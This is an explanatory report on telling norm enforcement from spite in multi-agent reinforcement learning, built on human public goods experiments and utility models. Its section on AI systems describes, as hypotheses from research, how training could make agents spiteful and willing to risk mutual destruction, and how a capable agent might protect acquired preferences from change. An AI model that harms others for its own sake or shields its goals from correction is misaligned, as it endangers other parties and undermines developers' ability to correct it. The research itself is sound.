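# Telling norm enforcement from spite in multi-agent learning systems

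## How can harming another player sustain cooperation?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several artificial agents share an environment, and each learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. Researchers often put these agents in social dilemmas, where each agent does best by leaving the effort to others, but all of them do badly if everyone does that. One long-studied remedy is punishment, which here means any action by which one agent lowers another's payoff, whatever the motive. The punishing agent usually lowers its own payoff too. An agent that punishes violations of a norm (a group's shared standard of which actions it permits) can keep the group cooperating. But an agent can also take the same action out of spite, a motivation to frustrate what another agent wants. The two are hard to tell apart in a system that learned its behaviour, because nobody wrote down a reason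 for any particular action.

The case for punishment as a support for cooperation comes largely from experiments with people, and much of it from one game.

### The public goods game

Four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to keep and how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four, regardless of what each put in. Every token contributed therefore returns 0.4 tokens to each player, including the contributor. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, an experiment with 182 male students in Germany, used these payoffs, as do many other experiments.

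The players face a dilemma because contributing all 20 tokens returns only 8 to the contributor, a loss of 12 regardless of what the others do, but 32 to the group as a whole. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 32 tokens; if nobody contributes, each ends with 20. But if one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the free rider ends with 44 tokens (the 20 kept plus 24 from the pool) and the contributors end with 24 each.

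In an added second stage, the players see who contributed what, and each may spend tokens to punish any of the others. Each token spent removes three from the target. Both the tokens spent and the tokens removed leave the game. A player who spends 4 tokens therefore takes 12 from someone who contributed nothing, which is exactly what that person gained by not contributing.

| Situation | Free rider | Punisher | Each of the other two |
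|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 | – | – | 32 (all four players) |
| One contributes 0, nobody punishes | 44 | – | 24 (all three contributors) |
| One contributes 0, one player assigns four points | 32 | 20 | 24 |

In the last row the free rider has 32 tokens, the same as if everyone had contributed. A player who expects four punishment points therefore earns the same by contributing or free riding. With five points, which cost 5 tokens to assign and take 15 from the free rider, free riding earns less than contributing.

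But punishers have to pay for those points. *Punish or perish?* (Sigmund, 2007), a review of the experimental and evolutionary literature, describes what should happen if players care only about their own income. Nobody punishes in the second stage, because punishing is costly. Everyone foresees this, so nobody contributes in the first stage either.

### When the punisher gets its money back

That prediction treats the game as a single encounter. Suppose instead that the same four people play again, and that the fine leads the free rider to contribute all 20 tokens in the next round. Each of the other three then earns 8 tokens more than it otherwise would. Over the two rounds, a punisher who spent 4 tokens on the fine earns 20 + 32 = 52, against 24 + 24 = 48 if it had not punished and the free rider had again contributed nothing. *Discriminatory punishment undermines the enforcement of group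 cooperation*, which had fixed groups of four play for 20 rounds with punishment and 20 without, uses the same return of 8 per contributor.

So punishment can be an ordinary investment. It needs no anger and no public spirit, only a target that responds and enough future in which to collect. Both conditions fit into one inequality. Let *q* be the probability that the fine turns the target into a lasting contributor, and let *w* be the probability, after each round, that the group plays another. The expected number of further rounds is then *w*/(1 − *w*), and four points pay for themselves when

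8 × *q* × *w*/(1 − *w*) > 4.

*w* has to exceed one third if the fine always works, one half if it works half the time, and five sixths if it works one time in ten. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) describes the same logic for the prisoner's dilemma, the two-player version of the problem. Cooperating now can be in a player's own interest if the partner's later cooperation depends on it and another round is likely enough. The paper reports that people cooperate more in repeated games than in single ones, and more still as another round becomes more likely.

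Four punishment points destroy 16 tokens (4 of the punisher's and 12 of the target's), while a full contribution adds only 12 tokens to the group's total. If the target then contributes fully, the punisher is ahead after one round, but the group as a whole, including the target, needs two. A group that punishes often and reforms slowly can therefore end up cooperating more but earning less.

Without repeated interaction, the punisher can't recoup its investment. It still spends 4 tokens, but if the target starts contributing, the benefit goes to the three strangers in the target's next group. Each of them gains the 8 tokens per round that the punisher might have gained, for a total of 24.

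### Second-order free riding

Even in a group that stays together, punishment creates a second dilemma. Over the two rounds above, the punisher earned 52 tokens, while the two contributors who did not punish each earned 24 + 32 = 56. They gained the same 8 tokens from the reformed player without spending 4 on punishment. All three would like the free rider punished, but each would prefer that another contributor do it. Benefiting from punishment that others pay for, while not punishing oneself, is called second-order free riding. Unlike an ordinary free rider, a second-order free rider may well contribute fully in the first stage.

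Sigmund describes how punishment fares over the long run in a population where successful strategies spread. A few punishers arriving among defectors (players who do not cooperate) have to punish nearly everyone they meet. In the four-player game, a single punisher facing three defectors would have to spend 12 tokens to cancel all their gains in one round. Such punishers die out before they change anything. A population made up mostly of punishers can easily keep defectors out, since nearly everyone fines a rare defector. But it cannot keep out players who contribute and do not punish. These players do as well as the punishers when nobody defects, and slightly better whenever somebody does. Their share drifts upward until too few punishers remain to deter defectors, who then replace both groups.

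An obvious fix is to punish those who fail to punish. This allows third-order free riders, who punish defectors but not non-punishers, and the problem repeats at each higher level. Sigmund adds that experiments had not found evidence of people engaging in this higher-order punishment. Other fixes change the payoffs. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) lists several from earlier work, including letting punishers take resources from the agents they punish and letting a reputation for punishing defectors bring better partners later. Either can make punishing worthwhile for the individual, but it also gives an agent a reason to punish that has little to do with whether the target contributes again.

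### What people did among strangers

By this arithmetic, self-interested people who never meet twice should not punish. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested that case in *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), the experiment later work most often starts from. As Sigmund describes it, groups played six rounds of a public goods game without punishment and then six with it. The experimenters formed new groups after every round, so no two players met twice. A player who paid to fine another could not recover the money from the target's later contributions, or earn a reputation for toughness with people they would meet again.

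The players punished anyway, mostly free riders, and cooperation rose. Sigmund gives combined contribution levels for this experiment and an earlier one by the same pair. Players contributed slightly more than half of their endowment on average without punishment and close to 60% with it. The difference was larger over repeated rounds, as contributions fell when players could not punish and climbed quickly towards 100% when they could. The earlier experiment included groups that stayed together, so strangers alone may have reached a lower level, but their contributions also rose.

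*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) found that players punished free riders heavily even when they gained nothing materially from it, and more heavily the further a free rider fell below the group's standard. The published version, under the same title (Fehr and Gächter, 2000), compared fixed groups with groups reshuffled every period. Punishment that grows with the shortfall looks like enforcement of a standard and is hard to explain as random aggression. But it could also come from players who enjoy hurting people and find free riders the most satisfying to hurt.

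Sigmund notes that in the 2002 experiment, average income was usually lower in rounds with punishment than in rounds without, because the fees and fines exceeded the gains from extra cooperation. He expects this to reverse in longer games, once most players cooperate and the threat of punishment is enough, but six rounds were too few to show it. The punishment was "altruistic" in its consequences, since the punisher pays and other people benefit, but that doesn't show that the punisher wanted them to benefit. The design ruled out later material gain as a motive but left several others possible.

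### From players to learning agents

Reinforcement learning researchers have adopted this setting with few changes, usually formalizing it as a Markov game. A Markov game has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and everyone's actions, and a reward function for each agent. An agent's policy maps what it observes to a probability for each action. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time, with later rewards usually counting somewhat less than immediate ones. The repeated public goods game is a small Markov game if the state records the last round's contributions and fines.

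In a simple example from *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) placed agents on a 100-by-100 grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four nearest neighbours. Using Q-learning, each agent kept a table of scores, one for cooperating and one for defecting at each possible number of cooperators nearby. After each round, it moved the relevant score towards the reward it had just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Cooperators fined each defecting neighbour with a probability of 0.2 per round. The fine reduced the defector's reward, and a fee reduced the cooperator's.

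Without punishment, about 47% of the agents cooperated. When the fee for punishing was low, cooperation rose smoothly as the fines grew. When the fee was high, small fines led to less cooperation than no fines. At a fee of 0.4, cooperation fell to nearly zero with fines of 0.62 or less but was high with fines of 0.63 or more. Only cooperators bore the fee, so the agents learned that cooperating reduced their rewards before they learned that the fines made defecting worse.

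The agents in this model, however, could choose only whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperators punished automatically, and only defectors could be punished. Dasgupta and Musolesi point out that many studies also assume agents can punish only defectors. Such models can show how fines affect a population, but not what an agent would do if it could fine anyone.

Other environments leave that choice open. In a typical one, agents move around a two-dimensional grid gathering food or tending a shared resource, and each can fire a penalty beam. An agent hit by the beam loses a fixed amount of reward, and the agent that fired it usually loses a smaller amount. The beam works on any agent, so the policy has to learn whether to fire it at an agent that depleted the resource, at one that tended it, or at nobody.

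The investment argument applies only partly to such agents. The discount factor, the weight a learner gives to the next step's reward relative to the present one, plays the role of *w* in the inequality above, and designers often set it at 0.9 or higher, far above what the inequality requires. But the target also has to respond before the punisher's current game ends. If the target's policy takes no account of having just been hit, it will change only through further training, perhaps many games later, and the punisher's return from the current game won't include the reward from that change. A lone punisher in training can then be in much the same position as a person among strangers.

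Designers can use reward shaping, which adds terms to an agent's training reward to steer what it learns, such as a small bonus for tending the shared resource. Some designers add a bonus for punishing violators. This solves the second-order problem by supplying an incentive from outside the game, and it gives the agent a new reason to fire at other players.

More cooperation does not always mean more reward. Dasgupta and Musolesi compared direct punishment, in which learning agents punish their own partners, with third-party punishment, in which they punish agents for what those agents did to somebody else. Third-party punishment produced a higher rate of cooperation, but populations that used direct punishment earned significantly more in total.

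### Reading the log

A simulation can record everything that happens in it, including the agents' positions and past actions at every moment, who fired, whom the beam hit and how much reward each agent lost. In the public goods game, a matching entry would show that player 2 spent four tokens on player 4, who had contributed nothing.

Players with different motives could produce that entry. One spends 4 tokens because it expects the fine to make player 4 contribute from the next round on, which would earn the punisher 8 tokens a round. Another wants player 4 to suffer for what it did and does not care about the next round. A third cares only about being behind. The fine cut the free rider's lead over it from 20 tokens (44 to 24) to 12 (32 to 20), and because each token spent takes three from the target, this player would also find it attractive to fine a contributor. A fourth likes to see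 others lose and happened to pick player 4. People in some societies do punish high contributors, so the last two motives are more than theoretical possibilities.

A learning agent's scores can be read directly, but they don't show why harming another player led to reward. A Q-table gives one number for each action in each state, which combines the reward deducted for the action, any bonus from the designer and the reward the agent expects afterwards. A high score for firing at a defector means that firing in that state has led to high reward. That reward could have come from the defector's later cooperation, a shaping bonus or a rival's removal from a contested patch of food, and an agent trained on any of these could have the same score.

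## What makes the same act enforcement in one case and spite in another?

The log entry for player 2's fine fits all four motives because they differ in the purpose of the loss, and the entry records only who lost what. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) bases its definition of spite on that difference. An agent is spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it has an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, meaning that it wants the harm even if nothing else follows from it.

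Macé and colleagues describe three kinds of spite. In generalised spite, an agent values frustrating others, whoever they are. A vengeful or retributive agent values harming those it believes have wronged it or broken a norm. In group-specific spite, an agent values harming anyone it associates with a particular group. Macé and colleagues consider generalised spite rare in people and vengefulness ubiquitous. The definition of spite covers vengeful agents because it includes the words "at least under some conditions", so a vengeful agent counts as spiteful even if nobody wrongs it and it never harms anyone.

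### Spite as a cost and spite as a motive

Biologists usually call an act spiteful if it harms both the target and the actor, which makes it hard to see how spite could evolve. By Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours a social act when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the reproductive success the actor loses, *b* is the reproductive success the target gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related compared with the population average. A harmful act has a negative *b*, so if *c* is positive, the condition can hold only when *r* is also negative, meaning that the target is less related to the actor than an average member of the population is.

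In *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024) call this evolutionary spite and describe examples of it as extraordinarily rare. Following Jensen's *Punishment and spite, the dark side of cooperation* (2010), they distinguish it from psychological spite, which leaves both sides worse off in the short term and may or may not benefit the actor later. In psychological spite, the actor's goal is to harm the target, and any benefit is secondary. They use "punishment" only for harm meant to change the target's later behavior, which is narrower than its use here.

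An act can be spite under a definition based on cost but not under one based on motive, or the reverse. Suppose player 2 fines the free rider in the hope of future contributions, and the free rider never changes. Both have lost tokens and nobody has gained, so the act is spite by cost, although its motive makes it a failed investment. Now suppose player 2 only wanted to see the free rider lose, and the free rider happens to reform. Player 2 comes out ahead after one more round, so the act had no net cost, but the motive was still spiteful. The definitions also disagree about harm that costs the actor nothing. Macé and colleagues' definition includes it if the actor wanted the harm for its own sake, while the biological definition excludes it.

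Other researchers use the word differently. *The 'spiteful' origins of human cooperation* (Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues, 2010) calls punishment by the injured party "spiteful" and punishment by a third party "altruistic". *Prejudice driven spite* (Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, 2025) uses the word for a bargaining strategy that offers little and demands much. In the experiments in *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful* (Jensen, Call and Tomasello), captive chimpanzees knocked away another chimpanzee's food if it had stolen the food from them, but not if they had merely ended up worse off. Three groups of researchers could agree on everything the animals did and still disagree about whether it was spite. Jensen and colleagues' title distinguishes vengeance from spite. Watson and colleagues read the behaviour as apparent punishment, with harm as a means. On Macé and colleagues'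 definition, a chimpanzee that wanted the thief to suffer would be spiteful because it was vengeful.

### Spite as a number

Economists write such motives into a utility function. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, gave player *i* the utility

*v*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ + Σ *β*ᵢⱼ *u*ⱼ, with *β*ᵢⱼ = (*a*ᵢ + *λa*ⱼ)/(1 + *λ*),

where *u*ᵢ is the player's own income and the sum runs over everyone else. The coefficient *a*ᵢ lies between −1 and 1. A player with a positive coefficient is altruistic, one with zero is selfish, and one with a negative coefficient is spiteful. The parameter *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets how far a player's regard for others depends on how altruistic or spiteful it believes them to be.

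Levine needed *λ* to explain the ultimatum game, in which one player demands a share of $10 and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. In the data he used, about half the players demanded around $6, and responders rejected about a third of demands around $7. If *λ* is zero, the middle group of players must be indifferent between accepting and rejecting a $7 demand, so 3 + 7*a* = 0 and *a* = −3/7. But players who dislike other people's income that much should demand $7 themselves, because even with the extra rejections it is worth 3.71 to them, compared with 3.43 for a $6 demand. Yet they demanded $6. If *λ* is positive, a fairly mild responder may reject a greedy demand because it marks the proposer as spiteful.

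A range of values fitted the data, and Levine settled on *λ* = 0.45 and three types of player: 20% with a coefficient of −0.9, 52% with −0.22 and 28% with 0.29. In the public goods game, each token spent on a fine removes three from the person fined, so fining is worthwhile in itself when the weight on that person's income is below −1/3. The middle type's weight is about −0.43 towards a player it knows to be of the most spiteful type, −0.22 towards its own type and −0.06 towards an altruist, so it would fine only the most spiteful players. The most spiteful type would fine anybody, and the altruists would fine nobody.

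Most players in Levine's model would punish selectively, in a way that could easily be mistaken for norm enforcement, although their utility contains no norm. Levine says they care whether their opponents are nice people, not whether they play fairly. A free rider risks punishment only because free riding suggests a nasty character.

### Four utilities and one fine

Levine also gave the general form, in which the weights *β*ᵢⱼ can depend on anything about the game. This form can describe the four players from the log. Two give zero weight to everyone else's income, one gives negative weight only to violators' income, and one gives negative weight to everyone else's income.

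They can all lead to the same fine, as in a round where players 1, 2 and 3 contribute 20 tokens each and player 4 contributes nothing. The norm is to contribute everything. Player 2 began the round with 115 tokens in total, and the others with 100 each. Player 2 may now spend 4 tokens to take 12 from one player of its choice, or do nothing. Let *x*ⱼ be the number of tokens that player *j* earns in this round, after any fines.

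| Player 2's disposition | Utility | Gain from fining player 4 (free rider) | Gain from fining player 1 (contributor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrer | *x*₂ + expected tokens from later rounds | +2 | −4 |
| Rival | *x*₂ + 6 if player 2 now has the highest total | +2 | −4 |
| Avenger | *x*₂ − 0.5 × (sum of *x*ⱼ over violators) | +2 | −4 |
| Generally spiteful | *x*₂ − 0.5 × (sum of *x*ⱼ over all others) | +2 | +2 |

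The deterrer expects the fine to turn player 4 into a lasting contributor half the time, and expects 1.5 more rounds on average. The fine costs 4 tokens and has an expected return of 8 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 6 tokens. The rival's designer pays a bonus of 6 tokens to whoever has the highest total after this round. Without the fine, player 4 would finish on 144 and player 2 on 139. With it, player 4 finishes on 132 and player 2 wins the bonus with 135. The avenger and the generally spiteful player each value player 4's loss of 12 tokens at 6. All four fine player 4, and they prefer the fine to doing nothing by the same margin, 2 tokens.

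These players would behave differently if the situation changed. The generally spiteful player picked player 4 by chance and would just as readily have fined a contributor. The rival fined player 4 for being in the lead. If player 1 had begun the round with 117 tokens and player 4 with 60, the rival would have left the free rider alone and fined player 1, again for a gain of 2. The avenger would still fine a free rider in the last round, when the deterrer would no longer have a reason to.

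Rivals, who punish to improve their standing relative to the target, may be common. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, argue from laboratory and field evidence that people often punish to draw level with the target or get ahead of it, and that much of what looks like spite serves this competitive purpose. The line between rivalry and spite is not sharp. A player that only wants to win a bonus has no interest in the leader's loss once the bonus is removed, but one that wants to be ahead for its own sake in effect puts a negative weight on the income of whoever leads, so it is arguably spiteful towards that player.

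### Target and motive

Whom an agent punishes and why it wants the harm can therefore vary separately.

| | Harm as a means (instrumental) | Harm as an end (intrinsic) |
|---|---|---|
| **Target violated the norm** | A player fines a free rider so that it will contribute next round | A player fines a free rider after the last round, simply to see it lose |
| **Target cooperated** | A player fines the contributor who leads the standings, to win the bonus | A player fines contributors because they belong to a group it dislikes |

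Antisocial punishment is punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher did. It can occur without spite, as in the rival's fine on player 1 or in intimidation. Jensen observes that punishment that works on free riders can also frighten others into doing almost anything. A player might fine a contributor to stop it from fining others, or to extract a favour outside the game. Such a fine is a deterrent, because it aims to change what the target does later, but it doesn't enforce a standard that the group shares. An agent can also punish a cooperator by mistake.

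An agent that harms only norm violators may still be spiteful. In four studies, Martínez and Maner found that people who scored higher on a measure of spitefulness were more willing to pay to punish selfish behaviour, and that a desire for retribution statistically accounted for the link. In *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017) identified two groups of people who rejected unfair offers in the ultimatum game, only one of which behaved generously elsewhere.

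Not everything in the upper left cell is enforcement, either. In the worked example, the rival's fine belongs there because its target, the leader, was a free rider and the harm was a means. But the rival would have fined the leader whatever the leader had contributed, so the fine was not a sanction, which is punishment given because the target violated a norm. The avenger's fine was a sanction because the violation triggered it, but it was also spiteful because the avenger wanted the target's loss. Enforcement depends on what about the target triggers the punishment, and spite depends on whether the punisher values the harm itself, so an act can be both, like the avenger's fine, or neither, like the rival's.

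### Is anger at free riders a kind of spite?

The two literatures disagree about the avenger. Macé and colleagues count it as spiteful and would prefer that AI systems not resemble it. Much of the work on human cooperation holds that the avenger's motive makes enforcement possible. *The emergence of human prosociality* groups this motive with envy and pleasure at others' misfortune as "negative other-regarding concerns", and argues that these have a place in prosocial behaviour because they can drive people to punish free riders who would otherwise exploit everyone else. An essay in Undark (2018) raises the possibility that spite came first, evolving as a way to gain relative advantage by harming others, without any link to cooperation, and that groups put it to use later.

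Part of this disagreement is only about levels of explanation. *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness (2013)* explains revenge by its function, which is to lower what the aggressor and any observers expect to gain by exploiting the avenger in future. The desire for revenge could have evolved because revenge deters, even if avengers don't have deterrence in mind, just as hunger evolved because eating keeps animals alive. A review of revenge research that Macé and colleagues quote suggests that deterrence may be among the weakest of the motives people act on.

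Whether a group needs agents that want the harm remains in dispute. The case for them rests on situations where a deterrer would give up. Among strangers, the deterrer would not pay for a fine, and player 4 could free ride safely. The avenger would still gain 2, and would also pay for the fifth point needed to make contributing the better choice. A free rider who knows it faces an avenger therefore has a reason to contribute, and the avenger may never have to punish. Macé and colleagues call this spite as a commitment device, and give it as one reason training might favour spiteful agents.

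This argument holds only if the free rider knows, or can guess, what kind of player it is facing. Macé and colleagues note that in evolutionary models where players cannot observe one another's preferences, selection does not favour preferences about other players' payoffs. Vengeance also reduces second-order free riding less than one might expect. In the utility above, the avenger values player 4's loss at 6 tokens no matter who inflicts it, so it would still rather that player 1 paid for the fine. Among strangers, its advantage over the deterrer is that it will pay if nobody else does.

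The case against avengers is that their motive has no natural stopping point. A deterrer stops when more harm would no longer change anyone's behaviour, while an avenger with a fixed negative weight stops only when more harm would sacrifice too much of its own reward. Macé and colleagues point out that people sometimes take revenge out of all proportion, and that some belief systems have included eternal torment for sinners. They suggest that this may happen when a tendency that arose for deterrence generalises badly.

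An agent can also make a threat credible without wanting the harm. It could settle in advance on a policy of punishing defectors, because having that policy deters them, and then carry it out even when punishing no longer benefits it. Decision theorists call such a policy updateless. The agent would punish the stranger as reliably as the avenger does, but would be content never to punish anyone. Macé and colleagues consider updateless policies possibly desirable in principle but expect them to be difficult to train. If these policies are hard to train, the human solution of wanting the harm may be easier to produce by accident.

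### Revenge, punishment and sanction

In cognitive science, *A cognitive model of punishment* (Giardini, Andrighetto and Conte, 2010) divides harmful responses more finely, into revenge, punishment and sanction, according to what the actor believes and what it wants others to believe or do. "Punishment" and "sanction" have narrower meanings in that paper than in this report.

In Giardini and colleagues' account, an avenger believes that somebody harmed it on purpose and that it has honour to restore in front of the offender and an audience. It wants the offender to suffer, and it wants both the offender and the onlookers to believe that it doesn't accept such treatment passively. Revenge may deter later attacks, but the avenger need not have that in mind. The account is slightly inconsistent about why the avenger wants the offender to suffer. Giardini and colleagues call the suffering a terminal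 goal, meaning one held for its own sake, but they also describe it as pivotal to changing what others think of the avenger. An avenger that would be satisfied with its honour restored and the offender unhurt wanted the suffering only as a means, so it would not be spiteful by Macé and colleagues' definition.

In this model, a punisher may want both to repay an offence in proportion and to stop the offender from repeating it. To prevent a repeat, the punisher leads the offender to believe, roughly, that another offence will bring another penalty, and the offender refrains because it wants to avoid that penalty. The deterrer in the table works the same way, except that it has no interest in repayment.

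A sanctioner also believes that the target broke a norm, and wants both the target and the audience to recognise the norm and the violation. Ideally, the target then complies because it accepts the norm, and not just to avoid the next fine. Giardini and colleagues hypothesised that such compliance would hold up better than compliance from fear and take fewer of the group's resources to maintain, and they planned experiments to test this.

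A sanction in this full sense needs a target that can form beliefs about rules. A fine lowers the value that a Q-learning agent assigns to free riding, but the agent cannot represent the idea that free riding is forbidden. Even a more capable agent might not be able to infer the rule from the fine alone. If player 4 in the worked example loses 12 tokens without explanation, it has to work out whether it was fined for breaking a rule or merely for having too many tokens, and either could be true.

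### Why the motive matters in an AI system

An avenger and a deterrer may fine the same players, but Macé and colleagues argue that which one a developer has trained matters because the two can behave differently when the stakes are high. Suppose a conflict would destroy 10 tokens on each side. An agent that cares only about its own tokens counts this as a loss of 10. One with a weight of −0.5 on its opponent's tokens counts it as a loss of 5, and one with a weight of −0.9 as a loss of 1. Spite therefore makes an agent less averse to mutual destruction. It also makes victory more rewarding, because the loser ends up with less. Some spiteful agents might also create suffering because they value it. Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because they expect a capable agent to protect its preferences from change, so spite acquired in training could last.

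A system could become spiteful even if nobody put a negative weight in its reward. Besides the commitment effect, Macé and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. If developers keep only the agent with the highest score in each game, an agent directly improves its chance of selection by harming the others, and wanting to harm them becomes a good proxy for wanting to win. If a system learns by imitating people who retaliate when it does them no good, it may learn their motive along with their behaviour. And a system may simply generalise badly from training that contained little or no pressure towards spite. The first two suggest simple remedies, such as selecting agents on absolute rather than relative performance and filtering spiteful examples out of the training data.

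Macé and colleagues were not confident that developers could reduce spite in a system whose goals had otherwise gone wrong. They also thought that, even if developers succeeded, other agents might offer worse deals to a system they saw as less spiteful. They expected this effect to be small, since other agents may not know how spiteful the system is, or may have committed to a course of action regardless.

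In 2023, Macé and colleagues wrote that they wanted AI systems to sometimes punish uncooperative behaviour in order to deter it, but without wanting to harm the transgressor. A developer who trains for that goal has to tell whether an agent is punishing to deter or out of spite, and they wrote that developers lacked the means to do this. They called for conceptual work on what would count as strong evidence of spite, and for practical tests, including automated ones and methods of examining the reasoning behind an agent's decision to punish.

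## Which experiments have separated the motives in people?

People who pay to fine someone may not know why they did it, or may not admit it. Experimenters therefore change the game so that one possible motive no longer gives anyone a reason to punish. If people still punish, at least some of them must have another motive. No single design removes every motive but one, so each result depends on which motives the experimenters left in.

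### Fining contributors in 16 cities

In early experiments, most of them in the United States and Western Europe, players mainly fined free riders. Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, 2008) ran the same experiment in 16 cities and found that this pattern was far from universal. Their 1,120 participants, all undergraduates, played the four-player public goods game with the payoffs and fines described earlier. Groups stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Players saw what everyone had contributed but never learned who had fined them.

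Herrmann and colleagues counted a fine as antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher, and as punishment of free riding if the target had contributed less. This definition compares the target's contribution with the punisher's, which may differ from the group's norm. If a player who contributed 2 tokens fined someone who contributed 5, the fine was antisocial, even if the group's norm was to contribute 20 and both players had violated it.

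Punishment of free riders differed only slightly between cities, but antisocial punishment, in which players fine people who contributed as much as they did or more, differed a great deal. It was lowest in Boston and highest in Muscat, and in some cities it was as harsh as the punishment of free riders. Cooperation was lower in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). Average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston with punishment, and from 4.9 to 11.5 without it. The option to punish raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

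Antisocial punishment may lower cooperation because free riders who expect fines even after contributing more have less reason to contribute. Free riders did respond less to fines in cities with more antisocial punishment. But participants in the cities where contributors were later punished most had also contributed less in the first round, before anyone could have reacted to a fine, so some of the correlation between antisocial punishment and low contributions probably reflects differences that existed before the experiment. When Herrmann and colleagues compared groups and adjusted for first-round contributions, each additional point of average antisocial punishment was still associated with contributions 2.2 tokens lower in later rounds. The difference was 1.3 tokens after they also adjusted for differences between cities.

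If revenge is a motive, players who received more fines in one round should give out more antisocial punishment in the next. Overall they did, even after adjusting for what the punisher and the target had contributed. The effect was clear in seven cities, weak in two and not statistically significant in the other seven. Players didn't know who had fined them, so those seeking revenge had to guess, and high contributors were the most likely suspects.

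Herrmann and colleagues also compared cities using two national measures: how justifiable survey respondents found tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and a rating of the rule of law. Antisocial punishment was harsher where people were more tolerant of such cheating and where the rule of law was weaker. These correlations help predict where contributors will face fines, but they are weak evidence of what any particular punisher wanted.

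Someone who fines a higher contributor cannot be enforcing a standard of contribution that they met and the target didn't. Most other motives remain possible. Groups stayed together, so players could fine someone in the hope of gaining from it in later rounds. A fine also cost the target three times as much as the punisher, so it could help a player who wanted to come out ahead of the target. Herrmann and colleagues add that players may resent people who make them look bad, or may dislike anyone who deviates from what the others do. Some may have fined equal contributors to get them to contribute more. In most cities, antisocial punishment fell as the target's contribution rose, which fits this explanation.

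A more direct test of revenge adds a third stage in which players learn who fined them and can fine those people back. Nikos Nikiforakis (2008) studied this kind of counter-punishment. But a player who fines back may want revenge or may be warning the other player not to do it again, and in a group that stays together both motives predict the same fine. Counter-punishment after the final round would be better evidence of revenge, because a warning would then come too late to protect the player in that game.

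### When a fine cannot change the gap

In *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) removed future rounds and, in one condition, kept fines from changing the difference in income between punisher and target. Students in Zurich played a single anonymous game in groups of three, each choosing to cooperate or defect. If all three cooperated, each earned 36 tokens. If all defected, each earned 20. A lone defector earned 44 and left the two cooperators with 24 each. Players also decided how much to spend on fining the others, separately for each combination of choices the other two might make.

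For 120 of the students, each token spent on punishment removed 2.5 tokens from a defector or 3⅓ from a cooperator. For another 93, each token spent removed one token from either, so punishment could not change the difference between the punisher's and the target's earnings.

| Who fined whom | Fine removes more than it costs | Fine removes what it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators who fined defectors | 68.5% | 59.6% |
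| Cooperators who fined cooperators | 6.8% | 0% |
| Defectors who fined other defectors | 40.4% | 2.2% |
| Defectors who fined cooperators | 34.0% | 0% |

Most cooperators still fined defectors when fines could not reduce inequality, although taking each token then cost them about 2.5 times as much. Those who did took an average of 8.0 tokens from a defector, compared with 8.3 when fines could reduce inequality. Falk and colleagues conclude that the fines were motivated mainly by retaliation. Cooperators also targeted defectors when fining other cooperators would have cost less, which counts against theories in which people compare their income only with the group's total or average.

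Many defectors fined others when a fine could improve their relative position, and they fined cooperators and defectors about equally often. When fines could no longer change the gap between their own income and the target's, only one of 46 defectors fined anybody. Falk and colleagues interpret this as a particular form of spite, a desire to increase that gap.

The evidence for that particular form is weaker than the table suggests, because the experiment changed both how much harm a token buys and how that harm affects the gap. Take a player who puts a weight of −0.5 on every token other people hold and doesn't care about being ahead. At the higher rate, spending one token to fine a cooperator destroys 3⅓ tokens, which is worth about 1.67 tokens to this player, so the fine is worthwhile. At the one-for-one rate, it destroys only one token, which is worth 0.5, so this player would stop fining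 just as the defectors did. Even the most spiteful type in Levine's model, with a weight of −0.9, would stop.

The same arithmetic makes the cooperators' behaviour more striking. When each token spent on a fine takes one token from the target, a player that fines only to harm the target must value the target's loss of a token more than a token of its own. The avenger described earlier, with a weight of −0.5 on violators' income, would not have paid for the fine.

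Asking people what they would do in every possible case may also have exaggerated the defectors' spite. Falk and colleagues reran the stronger-fine condition with 102 students who responded to what the others had actually done. The share of defectors who fined cooperators fell from 34.0% to 17.4% (four of 23). Cooperators fined defectors almost twice as heavily as before.

No later round followed, but the players learned how much others had fined them. A cooperator could therefore have paid to fine a defector in the hope that the defector would treat someone else better outside the laboratory.

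### Fines the target never learns about

*The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) tested whether people punish even when the punishment cannot teach the offender a lesson. In the game, a punisher and a bystander could each entrust 5 Swiss francs to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied the money. The trustee chose whether to return none, a quarter or half of it to one of the two players, and a computer decided how much the other received. The punisher then got another 5 francs and could spend any part of it to reduce the trustee's income. Each franc spent removed two francs. The 111 punishers, all men, each played 54 games against different people.

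In open games, the trustee learned from a message whether the punisher had fined him. In hidden games, a fined trustee lost the money but never found out why. He could not work it out from his final payment because he didn't know how much he had originally received. The punishers knew all this and had to pass a quiz on it before they started.

Punishers still fined trustees in hidden games, where the trustee never learned of the fine, and did so more often and more heavily when the trustee had returned nothing. A hidden fine cannot change the trustee's behaviour, so Crockett and colleagues attribute these fines to retribution. Players also secretly fined trustees who had cheated the bystander, although they spent less on this than on fining trustees who had cheated them personally.

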